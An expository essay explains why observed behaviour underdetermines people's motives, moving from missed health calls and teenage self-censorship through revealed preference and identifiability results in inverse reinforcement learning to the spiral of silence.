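# Why behaviour underdetermines reasoning: inferring motives from actions, and what it means for simulating people

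## How the same action can have different reasons

Two people can do the same thing for different reasons, and someone who sees only what they did may be unable to tell the reasons apart. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations equally well. It arises wherever people infer motives from behaviour, including votes, purchases, survey refusals and silence. It also matters to researchers who simulate people, whether with simple rule-following agents or with language models that play survey respondents, because they mostly test a simulation by comparing its behaviour with that of the people it represents. A close match can support a forecast as long as conditions stay the same, but it does not establish why people acted as they did or what they would do if someone changed the conditions.

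Two people can act the same way for different reasons, and what would help each of them depends on the reason. *What People Almost Did* (Kim and Boggust, 2026) uses two examples to argue that researchers should judge simulated people by their reasons as well as their actions. In one, a teenager drafts a post, worries about who will see it and deletes it, while another teenager never thinks of posting. A smaller audience might lead the first teenager to post but would make no difference to the second. In the other example, two pregnant women miss an automated call with health advice, one because she shares a phone with her household and the other because she distrusts the caller and lets it ring. Calling at another hour might reach the woman who shares a phone, but the woman who distrusts the caller would ignore that call too.

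Both pairs are plausible. For an earlier study, *Trust-Enabled Privacy* (2025), Kim and other colleagues interviewed teenagers who wanted to share small things, such as the eleven kernels left at the bottom of a bag of microwave popcorn. Many held back, some because a post seemed "not Instagram worthy". Researchers studying a mental-health project that phoned people with recorded reminders heard both explanations for unanswered calls in the same Indian villages (*Process evaluation of the systematic medical appraisal, referral and treatment (SMART)*). Most households had one mobile phone, which often stayed at home or went out with another relative. People also ignored unknown numbers, or feared that answering would use up their credit.

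A call log records very little of this. India's Kilkari programme phones pregnant women and new mothers once a week with a recorded message, making up to nine attempts to get through. According to *Analyzing and Predicting Low-Listenership Trends in a Large-Scale Mobile Health Program* (2023), its database holds the day and time of each attempt, and whether someone picked up or the line was busy, switched off or out of coverage. A switched-off phone points to a problem of access, but a phone that rings out could belong to either woman. *Learning to Call* (Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programme fails to reach about 23 per cent of women even after repeated attempts, so little is known about a large share of them.

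### Motives, beliefs and options

A motive is a want or fear that leads a person to act. A belief is something the person takes to be true about the situation, such as who will see a post. An option is an action the person can take at that moment. These three make up the reasoning behind an action, and changing any of them can change what the person does. The woman who shares a phone may want the health advice as much as anyone, but she doesn't have the option of answering. In another example from Kim and Boggust, a teenager deletes a post about a bad day because two friends are "leaky", meaning likely to screenshot it or pass it on. A teenager with the same fear of judgement but more discreet friends might well publish the post. Inferring a motive from an action therefore requires assumptions about the person's beliefs and options.

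Two models are observationally equivalent if they give the same probabilities to everything an observer records, although they differ in what stays hidden. A hidden quantity is identified if the data, together with stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. Identification fails when observationally equivalent models give that quantity different values. Both notions depend on what the observer records. Two models can be equivalent on a year of call logs but predict different answers when someone interviews the women, or different behaviour when someone changes the hour of the call.

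### One rate from three populations

Suppose that 30 per cent of some population speak up, say by raising a problem in an online forum. A person who speaks must have access to the forum, must want to speak, and must not face a deterrent strong enough to stop them. Write *a* for the share of people with access, *w* for the share of those with access who want to speak, and *n* for the share of those wanting to speak whom nothing deters. Then:

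rate of speaking = *a* × *w* × *n*

Each share counts only people who passed the previous stage, so the shares can be multiplied even if the factors influence one another. Three quite different populations give the same rate of 0.3.

| Main reason for silence | *a* × *w* × *n* | Rate now | Rate with the deterrent gone | Rate with access for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterest | 1.0 × 0.3 × 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
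| Limited access | 0.6 × 0.5 × 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Suppression | 1.0 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Of every hundred people in any of these populations, 30 speak and 70 stay silent. Under disinterest, all 70 do not want to speak. Under limited access, 40 have no way to speak and another 30 could but do not want to. Under suppression, 40 do not want to speak, while 30 want to but hold back. Removing the deterrent doubles the rate in the suppressed population and changes nothing in the other two. Opening the forum to everyone helps only under limited access. A simulation that reproduced the 0.3 exactly could be based on any row of the table, and a planner who used it to choose between the two reforms would get a different answer depending on the row.

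A larger sample would give a more precise rate, but all three rows would still fit it, as would infinitely many other combinations. The rate does rule out some combinations. No factor can exceed 1, so none can be below 0.3, which means at least 30 per cent of the population must have access. But the rate tells us little about the effect of removing the deterrent. The new rate could be anything from 0.3, if nobody was holding back, to 1.0, if everyone had access and wanted to speak and fear alone kept 70 per cent quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a similar example. If someone spends $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2, they cannot have bought six oranges, but they could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples.

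Measuring the factors themselves would help. If a survey established that everyone had access and that 60 per cent wanted to speak, *n* would be 0.3 / (1.0 × 0.6) = 0.5.

The last two columns of the table also depend on the assumption that each reform changes only one factor. That may be wrong, because people who gain access late may care less about the forum than those who already had it. If only a fifth of the newcomers wanted to speak, universal access would raise the rate in the limited-access population to 0.38 instead of 0.5.

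Distrust is a fourth possible motive, and it can lower either *n* or *w* in the formula. Villagers in the *Process evaluation of the systematic medical appraisal, referral and treatment (SMART)* described calls from phone companies in which pressing a key activated a paid service and drained their balance. Someone with that experience may want health advice and still not answer an unknown number. Distrust is then a deterrent that lowers *n*, and a familiar number or a guarantee that the call is free might be enough to remove it. But some patients in the same area stayed away from the clinic because they did not trust the doctors to treat them. They may not want the doctors' messages either, in which case distrust lowers *w* and a familiar number would not help. Attributing a missed call to distrust therefore does not show which reform would work.

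### Three ways in which behaviour hides reasoning

Kim and Boggust sort the ways in which behaviour obscures reasoning into missing actions, ambiguous actions and a shifting composition of reasons.

Reasoning that ends in a decision not to act usually leaves no record. For example, one citizen considers joining a protest, thinks about what an employer might do and stays at home, while a neighbour never thinks of going. Attendance figures do not distinguish between them. It is usually unknown how common such near-actions are, but a platform can sometimes count them. Das and Kramer (2013), in *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, studied 3.9 million users over 17 days and found that 71 per cent wrote and then withheld at least some content. Such data can distinguish a teenager who deletes a draft from one who never thinks of posting, but it does not by itself show why the draft was deleted. The teenager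 may have been afraid of how others would react, but people also delete jokes that have stopped seeming funny. Das and Kramer did find evidence that the audience a user has in mind plays a central part, which fits the explanation of fear, though a link across millions of users cannot establish the reason for any one deletion.

Actions that do occur can be just as hard to interpret. A junior employee may endorse a strategy because they fear dissent would hurt their career, while a senior colleague endorses it because they think it is right. Social scientists use the term equifinality for different processes leading to the same outcome. In the reverse case, multifinality, the same starting point leads to different outcomes. Kim and Boggust point out that fears about privacy drive some teenagers to withdraw and others to overshare. Even an observer who knew the motive could therefore not predict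 the action without knowing more.

Sometimes it is also unclear who acted. Scott, Ummer and colleagues (2021), in *Another voice in the crowd*, interviewed 29 women enrolled in Kilkari, along with husbands and other relatives. The woman was the main listener in only about a third of the households, and her husband was the main listener in another third. Spouses hardly ever discussed the messages. *Effects of an mHealth voice message service (mMitra) on maternal health knowledge* reports a similar finding from a trial of another Indian service. Twelve per cent of the women who should have been getting calls did not report receiving any, although the logs showed calls going to their numbers. Nearly half of those calls went unanswered, and relatives answered the rest, which look like successful calls in the logs.

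A platform's posting rate can hold steady for years while the people who post, and their reasons, change. Suppose half of a platform's users belong to the disinterested population in the table and half to the suppressed one. The posting rate is 0.3, and removing the deterrent would raise it to 0.45. Some years later, the suppressed users make up only a tenth of the total. The rate is still 0.3, so someone who tracked only the rate would see no change, but the same reform would now raise it to just 0.33.

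### Weber's woodcutter and Ryle's wink

Max Weber's *Definition of Sociology*, published posthumously in 1921, distinguishes two kinds of understanding. Someone who watches a man chop wood understands at once what he is doing, which Weber called observational understanding. Explanatory understanding means knowing why he does it. He may be earning a wage, laying in firewood, enjoying himself or working off a fit of rage. Weber wrote that actions that look the same to an observer may belong to "exceedingly various complexes of motive", and that their meanings may even be opposed. He also counted deliberately refraining as a form of action, so the teenager who deletes the draft acts, in Weber's sense, while the one who never thinks of posting does not.

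Weber argued that an interpretation of someone's motives, however clear it seems, remains a hypothesis until someone checks it against the course of events. Asking the person may not reveal the real motive, because conscious motives can conceal the ones that drive an action. His example of a successful check is Gresham's law, which says that undervalued coins drop out of circulation. People have good reason not to spend these coins, and statistics confirm that they disappear. Weber thought experiments were usually impossible, and in those cases he recommended comparing cases that are alike in everything except the motive under study.

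The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave an example that the anthropologist Clifford Geertz took up in *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973). Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. A third boy parodies the wink to amuse his cronies, and he may first practise the parody in front of a mirror. A camera would record the same movement every time. Ryle called a report of the movement alone a thin description, and a thick description adds what the boy is trying to do. Ryle insisted that the winker performs a single act, rather than moving an eyelid and also winking, and the thin description omits that this act was a wink.

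Ryle and Geertz meant slightly different things by "thick description". *A confusion of tongues* (Descombes, 2002) explains that for Ryle, a thick description was a thin one with adverbial information added, for example that the boy moved his eyelid deliberately, as a signal, to a friend. Geertz thought that anthropologists never have a thin description to start from and work with conflicting interpretations throughout. If Ryle is right, "missed call" is a neutral fact and the reason is one more detail to collect. On Geertz's view, "missed" is already an interpretation, and a poor one if the woman watched the phone ring without answering.

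### What more data could settle

Philosophers of science also use "underdetermination" for a much stronger claim. W. V. O. Quine held that two physical theories can contradict each other and still agree with every possible observation, including those that nobody will ever make. Newton-Smith and Lukes (1978) debated this claim in a two-part symposium, *The Underdetermination of Theory by Data*. Newton-Smith distinguished it from the uncontroversial point that the evidence gathered so far may not decide between two rival theories. He doubted that Quine had shown every theory to be underdetermined in the stronger sense, but argued that some could be. In his example, the history of the universe repeats itself exactly, for ever. Time may then be an endless line along which identical cycles follow one another, or it may be closed like a circle, so that each event happens once and lies in both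 the past and the future. No observation could decide between the two.

The underdetermination of motives is mostly transient, meaning that further evidence could resolve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from permanent underdetermination, which no possible evidence could resolve. It also reports a reply to Quine's followers by Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin, who argued that what can be observed changes as methods improve, so two theories with the same observable consequences today may differ tomorrow. Whether or not that reply works against Quine, it fits the case of the teenagers, because researchers couldn't see unposted drafts until someone with access to the platform's data counted them.

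In his half of the symposium, Lukes argued that social theories are harder to settle with evidence than physical ones because their terms are in dispute, the people who hold them have different interests, and many of their claims concern what would have happened under conditions nobody can recreate. Claims about motives also concern what would have happened under other conditions. Saying that fear of an audience kept a teenager quiet means, roughly, that the teenager would have posted to a different audience. But Lukes's main illustration was rival theories of the state, whose history nobody can rerun, whereas some claims about motives can be tested by changing the conditions. For example, a health programme can phone half of its subscribers at different hours.

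Dasgupta and colleagues varied the timing of Kilkari calls in a trial with about 6,400 women in each group. For one group, an algorithm used earlier calls to predict when each woman was likely to answer. Over two weeks, women in that group picked up 46.3 per cent of calls, against 44.8 per cent under the usual random timing. The difference is small but statistically significant, so at least some calls were missed because of when they were made. Timing may matter more than this difference suggests, since the algorithm had only three weeks of earlier calls to learn from. The trial did not change who was calling, so it cannot show how many women screen calls out of distrust.

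Interviews can only partly show whether people avoid calls deliberately. Scott and colleagues asked Kilkari families whether they had ever seen a call coming in and chosen not to take it. The families said they had not, and explained that they had been busy or that the phone had been out of credit, switched off or under repair. Only a few recognised the number. This is decent evidence against deliberate avoidance among the people interviewed. But the researchers had excluded women whose phones were rarely or never answered, reasonably expecting them to have little to say about the programme, and those women were the most likely to have been screening the calls.

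## What can be proved about recovering preferences from choices

### Revealed preference and its critics

In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed the theory of revealed preference, which economists use to infer what people want from what they choose. A shopper who buys tea when coffee was also affordable reveals a preference for tea. One purchase reveals little, but an economist can check whether a series of purchases is consistent, so that the same shopper doesn't buy coffee on another day when tea is affordable. If the choices are consistent in a suitably strict sense, there is a ranking of goods under which the shopper always chose the best affordable option. The ranking doesn't include the shopper's reasons, which Samuelson saw as an advantage because economics could then do without claims about people's minds.

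By Samuelson's method, an employee who stays silent at a meeting when they could speak reveals a preference for silence. Amartya Sen objected in a 1973 lecture, *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, that people also act on norms. One of Sen's examples was the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. If both stay silent because they think it wrong to betray a partner, Samuelson's method implies that each prefers silence. But each may prefer the shorter sentence and be following a norm against betrayal.

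The philosopher Daniel Hausman's main objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo kills himself because he wrongly believes Juliet is dead, even though he doesn't prefer death to a life with her. His choice reveals his preference only to someone who knows about this belief. Unlike Sen, Hausman counts the pull of a norm as part of what a person prefers all things considered, but both deny that a choice by itself reveals a preference.

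An economist can reply that "preference" is only shorthand for a pattern of choices. This answers both objections, but a preference in this sense cannot explain the pattern, and there is no reason to expect the pattern to last once beliefs or norms change.

### Modelling choices that have consequences

Two newer fields, dynamic discrete choice in economics and inverse reinforcement learning in machine learning, model beliefs explicitly. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two have arrived at nearly the same mathematics from different starting points. Economists mostly want to predict the effects of policies nobody has tried. Denmark, for example, has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data could not show what a tax cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish drivers' preferences under the high tax, then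 computed how they would behave under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. Machine-learning researchers mostly want to train machines by demonstration, because nobody knows how to write down the goal of a task like scrambling an egg.

The shared model has five parts. A *state* is the situation a person is in, and an *action* is something they can do there. The *reward*, *r*(*s*, *a*), measures how much the person wants to take action *a* in state *s*, apart from what the action leads to. The person has *beliefs* about how likely each action is to lead to each next state. A *discount factor* β, between 0 and 1, measures how much a reward next week counts compared with the same reward this week.

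The total value of an action, *Q*, combines its immediate reward with what the person expects afterwards:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β × (expected *V* of the next state)

Here *V*(*s*) is the value of being in state *s* at all, defined below. If people always took the action with the highest *Q*, they would do the same thing every time they were in the same state, and real people don't. Economists explain the variation by passing influences, such as a headache or a good mood, which the person knows about and the observer does not. If these influences follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the probability of each action is given by the softmax formula:

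probability of *a* in *s* = exp *Q*(*s*, *a*) / (sum of exp *Q* over all actions available in *s*)

Two actions with equal *Q* are equally likely, and an action whose *Q* is higher by 1 than the other's is chosen about 73 per cent of the time. The value of a state is the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. Machine-learning researchers get the same formula by assuming that the agent values unpredictability for its own sake. Rawat and Rust point out that this is a strange thing to assume about people.

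An observer who knows how often someone takes each action can work backwards from the formula to calculate the differences between the *Q* values. The remaining problem is to split each *Q* into what the person wants now and what they expect later.

### A reward that fits any behaviour

One method of recovering preferences from choices always fits the observed choices but explains nothing about them. Rawat and Rust note that an analyst can set the reward for each action to the logarithm of its observed probability. For an employee who stays silent at 70 per cent of meetings, the reward for silence is log 0.7, or −0.36, and the reward for speaking is log 0.3, or −1.20.

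The fit is perfect because these rewards give every state a value of exactly 0. The exponentials of the two rewards are 0.7 and 0.3, which sum to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Since all futures are worth the same, the employee has no reason to think about them, *Q* equals the immediate reward, and the softmax formula returns 0.7 and 0.3. The same construction works for any behaviour, any beliefs and any discount factor, so the perfect fit is no evidence that the rewards are right.

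In this reading the employee has a taste for silence, worth 0.85 more than speaking. Fear of what might follow would look exactly the same. Suppose that each time the employee speaks, there is a 10 per cent chance that the boss moves them permanently to a worse job, where they have nothing more to lose and speak half the time. Write *u* for the reward of speaking minus that of silence in the present job, and *L* for everything the employee would lose by the move. With a discount factor of 0.9, the observed behaviour implies:

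*u* − 0.9 × 0.1 × *L* = log(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.85

One equation cannot fix two unknowns. The table gives three of the infinitely many solutions.

| Reading | Taste for speaking, *u* | Loss from the move, *L* | Speaks now | Speaks if given a bonus worth 1 | Speaks if the risk is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distaste | −0.85 | 0 | 30% | 47% | 30% |
| Fear | 0.41 | 13.9 | 30% | 47% | 60% |
| Relief | −1.15 | −3.4 | 30% | 47% | 24% |

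The first row is the log-probability reward. In the second row, the employee likes speaking and dreads the move, so the fitted "taste" has the wrong sign. In the third, the employee dislikes speaking but would welcome the move, so removing the risk of a move takes away a reason to speak.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that this freedom is always present and measure how large it is. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *n* × *k* rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so behaviour supplies only *n* × (*k* − 1) independent numbers, and *n* remain free. An analyst can choose any value for each state, and exactly one set of rewards will match both those values and the behaviour. The employee has two states, the two jobs, so two numbers are free. One adds the same constant to every reward, which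 changes nothing, and the other is *L*.

All the readings agree about the bonus because they differ only by amounts that cancel over time. We can assign any number *h* to each job. Every week, we subtract the *h* of the current job from the reward and add the discounted average *h* of next week's job. The amount added one week is cancelled, on average, by the amount subtracted the next. Over the whole future, only the *h* of the starting job remains, and the employee's choices can't affect it. Machine-learning researchers call this reward shaping. A bonus doesn't change the odds of being moved, so the amounts still cancel. Removing the risk changes those odds, so amounts calculated from the old odds no longer cancel.

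Observationally equivalent rewards can therefore support some forecasts and not others. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that people's decision rules shift when policies change, so a model of the old rules is a poor guide to behaviour under the new policy. Rawat and Rust describe a similar problem in a robotics experiment by Fu and colleagues, in which a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to walk from demonstrations and the researchers then disabled two of its legs. An ant trained by a method that mixes the reward with the conditions of training failed completely. Another method, designed to separate the two, produced a reward from which the ant could learn to crawl.

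Lack of access causes a different error. Someone who can attend only 60 per cent of meetings, and speaks at half of those, also speaks at 30 per cent of all meetings. If the observer doesn't know about the absences, the fitted taste for speaking is again −0.85, although the person is equally inclined to speak and to stay silent. The model cannot represent this unless the analyst includes access among the states, because its passing influences are supposed to be changes of inclination, not missing options.

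### Assumptions that identify rewards or beliefs

Analysts add assumptions to get a single answer. A common one fixes the reward for one action, called the anchor, in every state. This removes one unknown per state, which is exactly as many as the choices left undetermined. If the discount factor and beliefs are also known, only one set of rewards fits the choices.

Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", and the employee example shows why. An analyst might reasonably think that saying nothing is worth nothing and set the reward for silence to 0 in both jobs, which gives the third row of the table. The employee speaks half the time in the worse job, and in this model a person whose choices are evenly split gains more from being able to follow passing inclinations. With silence worth the same in both jobs, the model therefore rates the worse job as the better one. The model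 fits the observed choices perfectly, but the analyst would then forecast from it that protecting employees from reprisals makes them quieter.

Some anchors are much easier to defend than others. Lee and colleagues studied people reading fiction in instalments and assumed that a reader who gives up a story gets nothing more from it. That seems right, but a similar assumption about an employee who stays silent is harder to defend, because the employee is still at work and still affected by whatever happens next.

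The same method can recover beliefs if the analyst already knows the rewards. Anderson and colleagues studied professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win, and used the direction of their serves to infer how likely the players thought each serve was to bring victory. In few situations are the rewards so clear. Most economists instead infer rewards by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true odds.

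Under that assumption, an analyst can mistake a false belief for a strange preference. If the employee thinks the risk of being moved is 10 per cent but it is really 1 per cent, an analyst who uses the true figure will overestimate the loss tenfold, at 139 instead of 13.9. The analyst would then recommend improving the worse job, although telling the employee the real odds would be cheaper and would probably do more. Hausman's objection therefore still applies to this model, which was meant to deal with it.

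Other restrictions limit what the reward can depend on. The method that let the ant crawl provably recovers the reward only if each action's outcome is certain and the reward depends on the state alone. Neither condition holds for the employee, who may like or dislike the act of speaking. An exclusion restriction instead assumes that some observed factor changes what will happen later but not how rewarding an action is now. If two employees differ only in how easily their bosses can move them, any difference in how often they speak must be due to what could happen later. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses such restrictions for people who give extra weight to the present, such as an employee who always intends to speak next week. Once the restrictions have determined how the person discounts the future, only one set of utilities fits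 the choices.

### Observing the same person in two environments

Instead of adding assumptions, a researcher can observe the person in a second environment. Cao and colleagues prove that this identifies the reward up to a constant if the two environments are sufficiently different, either in what actions lead to or in how the person discounts the future.

In the employee's case, suppose the boss credibly promises that nobody will be moved for speaking. The future then no longer depends on what the employee says, so the equation reduces to *u* alone. If the employee now speaks at 60 per cent of meetings, *u* is log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. Substituting this into the original equation gives *L* = 13.9. Only the second row of the table matches these values, so the two environments together determine the loss, which neither does alone.

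Assigning values to an environment's states would shift the reward of each action. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments "value-distinguishing" if the two can produce identical shifts only when the values in at least one of them are all equal. Data from such a pair determine the rewards except for an added constant. If values that vary across states in both environments can produce identical shifts, the data cannot rule those values out. Most pairs are value-distinguishing when actions have varied enough consequences. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Rolland and colleagues, turns this condition into an exact test on a system of linear equations. It also gives conditions for three environments and for two people who differ only in how they discount the future.

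The theorem has other conditions that are harder to meet in practice. The rewards must be the same in both environments, but a promise of no reprisals might also persuade the employee that the boss welcomes criticism, which could make speaking more rewarding in itself. The analyst must also know what the person believes. If the employee stays silent because they don't trust the promise, an analyst who assumes they do will mistake their fear for a distaste for speaking. Cao and colleagues also assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, not on which outcome follows.

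The environments must also differ enough for their effect on choices to show up in real data. If the boss cut the risk only from 10 to 9 per cent, the fearful employee would speak at about 32 per cent of meetings instead of 30. That difference is enough in principle to identify everything, but distinguishing the two rates would take thousands of meetings, and small errors in the measured rates would produce large errors in the estimated loss.

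However, the theorem allows that no reward may fit both environments. If none does, at least one of the assumptions is wrong. A single environment could never reveal this, because the log-probability reward always fits it.

Amin and Singh had earlier studied the case where the researcher can choose the environments, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They assume that people always take the best action. This makes identification harder, because a constant reward makes every action equally good and so fits any behaviour. Even so, a small number of well-chosen environments removes all the ambiguity that experiments can remove. Only the scale of the rewards and a constant added to them remain unknown, neither of which changes which action is best. Under the softmax model, the researcher can also recover the scale, because the more strongly people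 prefer their usual choice, the less often they depart from it.

### When the assumed link between preference and behaviour is wrong

Every result so far assumes that the analyst knows how people turn preferences into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what happens if that assumption is false. They examine the three standard models of how preferences lead to actions. In one, people always choose the best action. The other two are softmax models that differ in whether people allow for their own future variability.

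They first show that if a softmax model is correct and nothing about the environment changes, the remaining ambiguity is harmless, because every reward that fits the behaviour ranks all possible courses of action in the same order. This may be part of why the method works well for tasks such as recommending routes, where the roads are much the same when people use the recommendations as when they made the trips used to estimate the model. Rawat and Rust describe a model for Google Maps, estimated from 110 million trips, that improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

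The guarantee no longer holds if the environment changes even slightly. Skalse and Abate allow the reward to depend on the outcome as well as the action, so the employee might feel differently about speaking and keeping the job than about speaking and losing it. Behaviour reveals only the average of these two feelings, weighted by the 90 and 10 per cent odds. That average could come from mild pleasure in both cases, or from enormous pleasure in one offset by enormous pain in the other. Because the two feelings can be arbitrarily strong, even a tiny change in the odds could reverse the forecast.

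Some errors in the model are harmless, but others lead to wrong conclusions even when the environment stays the same. If the analyst misjudges how erratic people are in general, all the inferred rewards are too large or too small, but their order is right. One of the softmax models tolerates much more error if the analyst only needs to know which action is best. It gives the right answer for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best one most often. This still excludes the employee who keeps putting off speaking until next week, because their most frequent action is not the one that serves them best. The model in which people always choose the best action tolerates no error.

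The most worrying results show that if the analyst is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the consequences of actions, the inferred reward can be nearly unrelated to the true one. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between the two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and show that, with such an error, the analyst cannot guarantee a difference below 0.5. In the case of the discount factor, this is because reward shaping adds amounts that cancel over time only at the correct discount factor. These amounts can be arbitrarily large, so what remains at a different discount factor can be large too.

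These are worst cases, and it is not clear how often anything like them occurs. For example, Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large mistakes about preferences, but their proof relies on people who hardly care what happens. If someone is almost indifferent between speaking and staying silent, recording that they speak 51 per cent of the time instead of 49 reverses the inferred preference, but acting on the mistake would do them little harm. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, which Skalse and Abate cite, wrong models of behaviour did produce large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. This is some reason to think better psychology would help, although the theorems do not guarantee it.

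### Preferences and rationality cannot both be inferred from behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we cannot fix a wrong model of people's reasoning by using behaviour alone to learn both how they reason and what they want. They describe a person as a reward combined with a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. Their theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

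Their model has no chance in it, so "silent 70 per cent of the time" has to become a complete list of when the employee speaks and when not. Three absurd descriptions fit any such list:

- The indifferent employee wants nothing, and has a planner that produces exactly this pattern of speech and silence regardless.
- The greedy employee gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the list contains and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
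- The anti-greedy employee loses 1 each time for doing what the list contains, would lose nothing by doing anything else, and always takes the worst action available.

A sensible description, in which the employee wants to be heard but is afraid and perhaps exaggerates the danger, fits the behaviour no better than these. The behaviour also fits an employee who wants the opposite of all those things and is systematically bad at getting it.

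Watching the employee in more environments doesn't help, because the list already covers every situation, including those in which the boss promises no reprisals. This problem is deeper than the one Cao and colleagues solved, because they assumed they knew the planner. It also affects anyone trying to act on the employee's behalf. Whatever the helper does, some reward is consistent with everything the employee has done and puts the helper's shortfall at no less than half the largest possible.

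Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that choosing the simplest account that fits does not rule out the absurd descriptions, though most scientists would reject them as contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Running a planner on a reward generates the behaviour that the pair fits, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each of the absurd pairs consists of the behaviour plus a few lines of code, so all of them are close to that minimum. A sensible pair has to include more, such as how strong each of the person's biases is and when it applies. For example, people's estimates of what goods are worth drift towards irrelevant numbers they have just seen, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity also barely favours a pair over its mirror image, which needs only two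 extra minus signs.

The argument depends on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, a single character could stand for the sensible pair, making it the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which a few basic operations, such as flipping a sign or picking the largest number from a list, take little code. They admit that there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. This is a real gap, but it may not help a critic much. Someone who picks a language because it makes human motives short to describe has already assumed a good deal about those motives, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that some such assumption is unavoidable.

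The claim that sensible descriptions are much longer than absurd ones is easier to challenge. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture, arguing that biases are difficult to specify and that people disagree about what is rational. In a study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If the conjecture were false, a preference for simplicity might rule out the indifferent and greedy employees, but it would still give no way to choose between the sensible description and its mirror image.

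Examining a person's internal reasoning might help identify their motives. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and believe, based on the odds, that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confident manner, that his hand is stronger. These opposite motives lead to the same action because her beliefs also differ. If Alice were a computer program, reading the code could settle the question by showing whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner. But the reader would have to trust that a variable named "Bob's behaviour" represented his behaviour, and a human brain doesn't have labelled variables.

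### Ordinary judgements of motive

People constantly attribute motives to each other and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions not learned from observation alone, for instance that people mostly try to get what they want and are not systematically wrong about how to get it. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions include a view of how to act well given one's aims. The theorem shows that behaviour cannot prove these assumptions, but it doesn't show that they are false or that the anti-greedy employee is as good a guess as the frightened one.

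How much this matters depends on why someone wants to know the motive. A manager who only wants to know whether a promise of no reprisals will get people talking doesn't need to know whether the employee is sensible or perverse. All of Armstrong and Mindermann's descriptions produce the same behaviour in every situation, so they all predict the same response to the promise. But nobody has seen the employee in every situation. Distaste, fear and relief fit the existing record equally well and predict different responses, and the manager can find out which is right by making the promise and watching what happens.

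Knowing what would be good for the employee takes more than that. If the employee speaks freely after the promise, most people would conclude that they had wanted to speak all along and that the promise helped them. This conclusion is reasonable, but it depends partly on the assumption that people who are free to choose tend to choose what they want, which no further record of the employee's behaviour could establish.

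## Silence: disinterest, agreement and fear

Silence here means not voicing a view in public, at work or online. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) describes a professor who resolves to attack the university's policies at a faculty meeting but then says nothing. The professor may be afraid of seeming disloyal, may expect no one else to agree, or may have concluded that the university would shelve any reform. A colleague who also says nothing may agree with the policies or have no opinion about them.

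### Falling quiet when outnumbered

The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann built a theory around the fear of being in a minority. Before the West German election of 1965, her polls had the two main parties level for months, while more and more voters expected the Christian Democrats to win. At the last minute, several per cent of voters swung to them. Noelle-Neumann called the process she proposed the spiral of silence, and it works as follows:

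1. People fear isolation, so they keep track of which opinions others approve of.
2. Those who think their opinion is gaining ground speak up, and those who think it is losing ground keep quiet.
3. Everyone now hears more from one side and overestimates its support.
4. More people on the other side conclude that they are outnumbered and fall silent, until only a hard core still argues.

People in the majority can fall silent because they wrongly believe they are in the minority, and their silence then seems to confirm that belief. Nekmat (2019) suggests that faulty impressions of opinion online partly explain why the Brexit vote and the 2016 American election caused such disbelief.

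Researchers usually test the theory by asking people what they think, what they believe others think, and how willing they would be to speak. Noelle-Neumann tested willingness by asking people to imagine a five-hour train journey with a talkative stranger who held a definite view on some controversy. In *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018), Matthes and colleagues combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between feeling supported and expressing an opinion. If half of a population felt supported and half of it spoke up, this correlation would mean that 55 per cent of those who felt supported spoke up, against 45 per cent of the rest. An earlier meta-analysis of 17 studies, by Glynn, Hayes and Shanahan in 1997, found a correlation of only about 0.05.

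The effect was no weaker online than offline. It was largest when people talked with family, friends or neighbours about issues they met in daily life, at 0.34, or 67 per cent against 33 in the same imaginary population. This is a little surprising for a theory about public opinion, but people may have more to lose by falling out with their neighbours than with a stranger on a train.

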